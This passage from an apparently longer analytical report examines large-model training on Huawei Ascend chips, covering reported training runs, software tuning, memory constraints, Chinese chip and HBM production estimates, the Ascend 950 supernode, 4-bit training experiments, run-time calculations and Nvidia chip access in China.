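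Comparing pre-training losses, which measure how well models predict text before any post-training, would address this more directly. Measuring the loss of both an Ascend-trained model and an Nvidia-trained model on the same text would show how much each had learned from its compute. The loss curve in *Pangu Ultra* can't be used for this because Huawei measured loss on its own data and with its own vocabulary of 153,376 tokens. A model with a larger vocabulary makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token isn't comparable with that of a model with a smaller vocabulary.

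The final run is also a small part of what a leading lab spends on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40% utilization. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, under 2% of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving users, but some pays for the experiments that make the final run efficient. Comparing only the largest runs leaves out the gap in spending on these experiments.

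### What the completed runs share

Several developers designed their models to suit the chip. In *Pangu Ultra MoE*'s simulations, cutting the layers from 66 to 61 at the same width raised training speed by nearly 15%. China Telecom measured a gain of about 10% when it gave Xing4.1 fewer, wider layers. Meituan arranged LongCat's layers so that the chips keep computing while tokens move between them.

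The Shenzhen team trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend chips, although the model was designed mainly around other hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that the chip's vector units accounted for more than a third of the computing time, but did arithmetic for only about 15% of the time they were in use. They spent most of the rest loading and storing data. A model can therefore be trained on Ascend even if its shape doesn't suit the chip, though a suitable shape saves time.

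Tuning the software made a much larger difference. It raised the speed of Pangu Ultra MoE by a factor of 1.6, V4-Pro by 2.9 and iFlytek's MoE training by 3.1. These gains came from many small fixes, some of which, such as China Telecom's change to the power-saving firmware, needed access that an ordinary customer doesn't have. iFlytek spent seven months tuning its MoE training, and Meituan had been adapting its software to Chinese chips since 2023.

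Memory was a constraint in nearly every run described in detail. Huawei, Meituan and the Shenzhen team all recomputed data or moved it off the chips to save space. *Intern Lumina U2* also names memory per chip as the limit on how its developers could train their image model. They cut peak memory to fit longer sequences on each chip, because the length that fits determines their training efficiency. With 64 GB per die, developers have to make compromises that they could avoid on chips with more memory.

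Huawei's engineers took part in nine of the eleven attempts in the table. For LongCat-2.0 and V4-Flash, their role is unknown.

Beyond that, the runs differ in their software and in how they split the model across chips. Huawei divided Pangu Ultra MoE's matrices among eight chips and its layers among 16 pipeline stages. The Shenzhen team divided V4-Pro's attention matrices between only two chips. China Telecom trained Xing4.1 without a pipeline and used MindSpore, where Huawei had used Megatron. Much of this variation comes from the hardware, since some layouts that are practical on a supernode would be very slow on a 910B cluster. A newcomer can borrow techniques from these projects, but no standard configuration exists.

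### Why some attempts succeeded and others failed

One explanation for all these results is that Ascend was immature in 2025, when DeepSeek failed, and had matured by 2026, when Meituan succeeded. The number of users and the size of the clusters, which grew from about 8,000 chips to 50,000, both support this.

Training speed per die has not risen steadily. Pangu Ultra MoE achieved 56 TFLOPS of useful work per die in May 2025 and about 76 in June, if Huawei's later figure is comparable. In 2026, LongCat-2.0 achieved 67, and openPangu-2.0-Pro achieved 59 in Huawei's own test. The newer models have more experts or fewer active parameters, which makes them harder to run efficiently, so the software may have improved more than these figures suggest. The amount of compute used in the largest training run hasn't grown either.

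Performance before tuning is more encouraging. iFlytek's MoE training began at 30% of an A800's performance in March 2025. China Telecom says its 910C system had 60% of an unnamed Nvidia chip's performance before tuning, apparently at equal theoretical peaks. If the two measurements are comparable, a new user's initial gap to Nvidia has narrowed from 70 percentage points to 40. An unusual model can still start very low, as the Shenzhen team's did at 12%. The platform seems to have matured in that more developers can use it on more chips, though each die does about as much work as before.

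Another explanation is selective publication. No developer is known to have reported a failure among the eleven attempts. DeepSeek's trouble with R2, its training failure in mid-2025 and Huawei's failed 230-billion-parameter model all became public through anonymous sources. If developers publish only their successes, ten completed runs could come from 12 attempts or from 50, so the failure rate can't be inferred from them.

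Selection probably also affects what the papers report. The Shenzhen team writes that it presents its stability evidence by "retaining only the larger SFT stability run" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). The paper gives test scores for models from smaller runs, but doesn't report how stable those runs were. Developers also choose which efficiency figures to publish. The three published MFUs are all 30% or higher after tuning, while those calculated from the published speeds of LongCat-2.0 and openPangu-2.0-Pro are below 20%. Among developers generally, Reflection is the exception because it published a low figure, 21%.

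Selective publication also biases the Nvidia side of the comparison. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 came from very capable engineering teams, and the average Nvidia user probably does worse. Selective publication can hide how often training on Ascend fails and how much trouble it causes, but the completed runs still show that it can be done.

The remaining explanation is that success depends on support from Huawei. No documented large pre-training run on Ascend is known to have taken place without it. But DeepSeek failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, so support alone isn't enough. The amount of support may matter, since iFlytek and China Telecom worked much more closely with Huawei than DeepSeek did. However, the developers with the most support also had the most time, and there are too few documented runs to tell which made the difference.

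DeepSeek and Huawei were using Ascend in the same months of 2025, so support and time together explain the contrast between them better than Ascend's maturity does. Maturity better explains how Meituan could run 50,000 chips a year later. Neither explanation accounts for DeepSeek's decision to give up, which was probably due in part to the Nvidia chips it already had.

The clearest test of how much Huawei's support matters would be a large pre-training run by a developer using only public software and no help from Huawei. Such a run has become more feasible since September 2026, when Huawei released its pre-training code. Meituan may already have done something close to this, but it hasn't disclosed whether Huawei's engineers helped.

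## How many chips and clusters China has for training

Meituan used 50,000 Chinese accelerators to train LongCat-2.0. China may not be able to run several such projects at once, because the same chips are also needed to serve users, run the experiments that come before a large run, and train competing models.

Serving users can take more chips than training. 量子位 reports that flagship open models have begun running on clusters of around 100,000 Chinese chips, twice the size of Meituan's. Many developers also share the chips available for training. According to 量子位, Huawei said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models natively on Ascend. A year earlier, Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 300 supernodes of 910C chips to over 20 customers, an average of about 15 supernodes, or under 6,000 chips, per customer. Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture*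 quotes a forecast that China will have six or seven frontier AI labs over the next two years.

By a rough calculation, any one model may get only a small fraction of the Ascend chips' computing capacity. The chips that Huawei probably shipped in 2025 could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations a year at their theoretical peak. Suppose half of them serve users, seven labs share the rest equally, and each lab spends a fifth of its share on its largest run. At 30% MFU, that run gets about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 0.4% of the total. The shares are assumptions, but Blablová and Rahman made a similar argument in 2025. They estimated a theoretical total of 10²⁸ operations a year and thought it was probably too little for leading models once developers had divided it up.

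### Production and shipments

Estimates of Ascend production in 2025 differ by a factor of two. Blablová and Rahman cited a reported Huawei target of 400,000 chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C. Epoch AI later estimated production at 800,000. The two higher estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's model uses some of the same data on memory supplies.

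Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, which matches what the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expects to ship. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story from 2025, describes a Huawei plan for up to 1.6 million dies, including enough for 600,000 of the 910C. Because the 910C and the newer Ascend 950 each contain two compute dies, 1.6 million dies would make only about 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

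Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Units | Memory | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | Processing prompts, recommendations |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | Training and inference |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese | Training and generating text |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign, smuggled | Training and generating text |

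Half of these chips are therefore a type Huawei designed for inference and recommendation systems. Epoch AI calculates that all 1.5 million together have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year equals 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei's output below 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators within China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). All makers together shipped 2.008 million. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. That is possible, since the Ascend 950DT was due only late in the year, but 1.5 million looks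 optimistic given IDC's figure.

### Manufacturing yield and memory

Many of the chips in the Ascend 910C runs were partly made outside China. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of American export controls. They expected this stock to run out by about mid-2026. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory, from either Samsung or SK Hynix. A successful run on such chips is evidence about Huawei's design and software, but not about whether Chinese factories can supply enough chips for the next run.

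SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now has to replace TSMC's dies. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that an Ascend chip takes eight months to make, from starting the wafer to finishing the chip, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC.

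Large dies make low yields worse, because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

*e*^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. The same defect rate would give a yield of only 12% for an 800 mm² die. It would also give about 18% for the 910C's dies, which measure some 665 mm², and 35% for the Ascend 950's, at about 400 mm². Since more of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, each wafer would produce about 3.3 times as many good ones. This is probably why Huawei made the new dies smaller, although each then has less room for computing circuits.

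Patel and colleagues think SMIC can make enough dies and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the bottleneck. HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor, so that data can move between memory and processor very quickly. Training needs this speed because the chip constantly reads and writes parameters, gradients and intermediate results.

China acquired about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung sent seven million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

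In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs is very similar. Epoch AI's total for all Ascend chips is much higher, mainly because Huawei put slower memory in the 950PR and still had foreign HBM for the 910C. Total Ascend shipments can therefore rise much more than the number of chips suited to training.

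Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Even with that growth, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would equal about a million H100s, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. By then the weaker performance of each Ascend chip would also be a major constraint.

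### The Ascend 950 and its supernode

The 950PR and 950DT use the same computing dies but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second. The 950DT, the version for training, has up to 144 GB with a bandwidth of 4 TB per second, compared with 3.2 TB per second for the 910C. It can also exchange data with other chips at 1 TB per second in each direction, about two and a half times as fast as the 910C.

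The new chip's arithmetic is faster than the 910C's only at low precision. It peaks at 919 TFLOPS at 8-bit precision but 486 at 16-bit, well below the 910C's 752. A developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic could therefore lose speed by switching to the newer chip.

Huawei's Xu promised a supernode of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs with 17 times the training performance of the existing supernode of 384 910Cs. It would have about 21 times as many chips, so each would deliver about 20% less training performance than a 910C. Xu did not say which model or precision the comparison assumed.

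The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the supernode that went on sale in September 2026, has 1,024 chips, according to 智东西. That is an eighth of the number in Xu's plan, but more than twice the number in the 910C supernode. If every chip had 144 GB of memory, the supernode would have 147 TB in total. 智东西 also reports that the links between chips are 2.1 times as fast as in the previous generation.

In the full design, 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and eight groups make up the 8,192. Epoch AI notes that each chip can send 1 TB per second into the network, but transfers between distant chips may be slower because they share links. Nvidia's current system gives each chip 0.9 TB per second to any of the other 71 in its rack, but only 0.1 TB per second beyond it. Huawei's larger supernode could therefore help with models whose experts are spread across many chips, if the software keeps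 the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

Huawei's largest systems so far exist only as announcements. TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) lists an Atlas 950 SuperCluster with over 500,000 chips and an Atlas 960 SuperCluster with over a million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, too few for even one Atlas 950 SuperCluster. In September 2026 Huawei presented Peerium, an architecture meant to make a million chips work as one computer. Live Science writes that Huawei's engineers say it can do this "one day".

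The next chip, the Ascend 960, will be commercially available in 2027, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei moved the training version forward by three quarters but admitted that supply can't keep up with demand. An earlier launch adds little training capacity if memory for the chips isn't available.

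### Training on the new generation, and 4-bit arithmetic

No developer has published a detailed account of a large pre-training run on the Ascend 950. 智东西 reports that clusters of about 10,000 chips have trained stably for a month, but the article is strongly promotional and doesn't name the model or give the number of tokens or faults. A technical report on the flagship model that iFlytek planned for the Ascend 950 would be much better evidence.

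Researchers have tested pre-training with 4-bit numbers on Ascend chips. Numbers with fewer bits take less memory and need simpler circuits, and the Ascend 950's peak throughput is twice as high at 4-bit precision as at 8-bit. But four bits can represent only 16 values, so groups of numbers share a scale factor to cover a wider range. If the scale fits poorly, small values round to zero or large ones are capped, and training can fail.

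The 2026 experiments compared Huawei's HiFloat4 format with the industry format MXFP4 and Nvidia's NVFP4. The researchers trained dense models with one and eight billion parameters and an MoE model with 30 billion, using 4-bit numbers for all the main matrix multiplications.

| Format | Extra measures | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| HiFloat4 | None | 1.55% |
| MXFP4 | Full set of stabilizing techniques | 1.79% |
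| NVFP4 | An additional scale factor for each matrix | 2.00% |

The relative loss shows how much the 4-bit format reduces accuracy, so lower is better. HiFloat4 did slightly better than the others, but its main advantage was that it trained without extra measures, which usually run at higher precision and use up some of the time saved. NVFP4 failed to train without its additional scale factor, whichever other techniques the researchers tried.

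These models are far smaller than LongCat-2.0, and instability often appears only in larger models and longer runs. Xu's roadmap also lists HiFloat4 for the Ascend 960, while the Ascend 950 supports MXFP4. The results are therefore evidence about accuracy, but they don't show that 4-bit training will be faster on the chips Huawei now sells.

### How long a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about ten times as large as the largest documented Ascend runs, and larger than the runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. That makes it a useful test of China's capacity, although the very largest models probably took several times as much. With a peak of 752 TFLOPS per 910C and an MFU of 30%, 50,000 chips perform

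50,000 × (752 × 10¹²) × 0.30 ≈ 1.13 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Dividing 10²⁶ by that speed gives 8.9 million seconds, or 103 days. This assumes that the cluster never stops. To allow for interruptions, one divides the time by the share spent on work that survives into the final model:

| MFU | No interruptions | 96% useful time | 77% useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77 days | 80 days | 100 days |
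| 30% | 103 days | 107 days | 133 days |
| 18% | 171 days | 178 days | 222 days |

The 96% is China Telecom's figure for availability, which may be a less strict measure than useful time. The 77% is Reflection's figure for its Nvidia cluster. Meituan's published throughput implies an MFU of about 18%. At that MFU, a run that looks like it should take three months takes about six, even with few interruptions.

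All the times double if the 50,000 "chips" are single dies, as Meituan's very probably were. Without interruptions, the run would take 159 days in 16-bit arithmetic and 84 days in 8-bit on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs at 30% MFU.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 89,000 Ascend 910C chips, or 232 supernodes, to finish in 100 days at 18% MFU and 96% useful time. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes by September 2026, so China has enough hardware for such a run if one developer can use nearly a quarter of it. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would need about 445,000 chips, more than the 384,000 in 1,000 supernodes. Higher utilization or a longer run would reduce that number, but the developer would still need a large part of the national supply.

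### Access to Nvidia chips

Chinese developers still buy Nvidia chips. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier but still 34% of the market. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese makers now supply more than half of the market, but Nvidia remains dominant in training the most advanced models.

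Company leaders describe a steeper decline for Nvidia. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Xu's claim that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China. That contradicts IDC's figures for the first half, though it could be true of later months because the gap was closing fast. Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying the company had "dropped to zero" in China. That is hard to reconcile with 678,000 shipments unless Huang meant a particular period or type of chip.

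The training capacity of these Nvidia shipments depends on which chips they contain. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC does not give the product mix or state whether it includes the advanced B200 and B300. If all the chips were H200s, they would have about twice the computing power of Huawei's shipments in the same period, but if they were all H20s, a much slower chip made for China, they would have less than a third of Huawei's.

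American rules allow some chip sales to China. Forkast reports that since January 2026 the US Commerce Department has reviewed exports case by case for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Total processing performance is roughly peak speed in TFLOPS multiplied by bits per value. An H200 scores about 15,800, a 910C about 12,000 and a B200 about 36,000. The rule can therefore allow chips faster than any Ascend, but it excludes Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Exporters must also meet six conditions, including independent laboratory tests and limits on quantity.

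Companies need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026). This protects demand for Ascend but pushes developers towards chips that are harder to train on.

Smuggling is another source. Blablová and Rahman think tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips probably reached China illegally in 2024, when legal deliveries were about a million. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which a count of shipments to China would miss. How many they rent is unclear, partly because developers such as DeepSeek don't disclose which chips trained their latest models.
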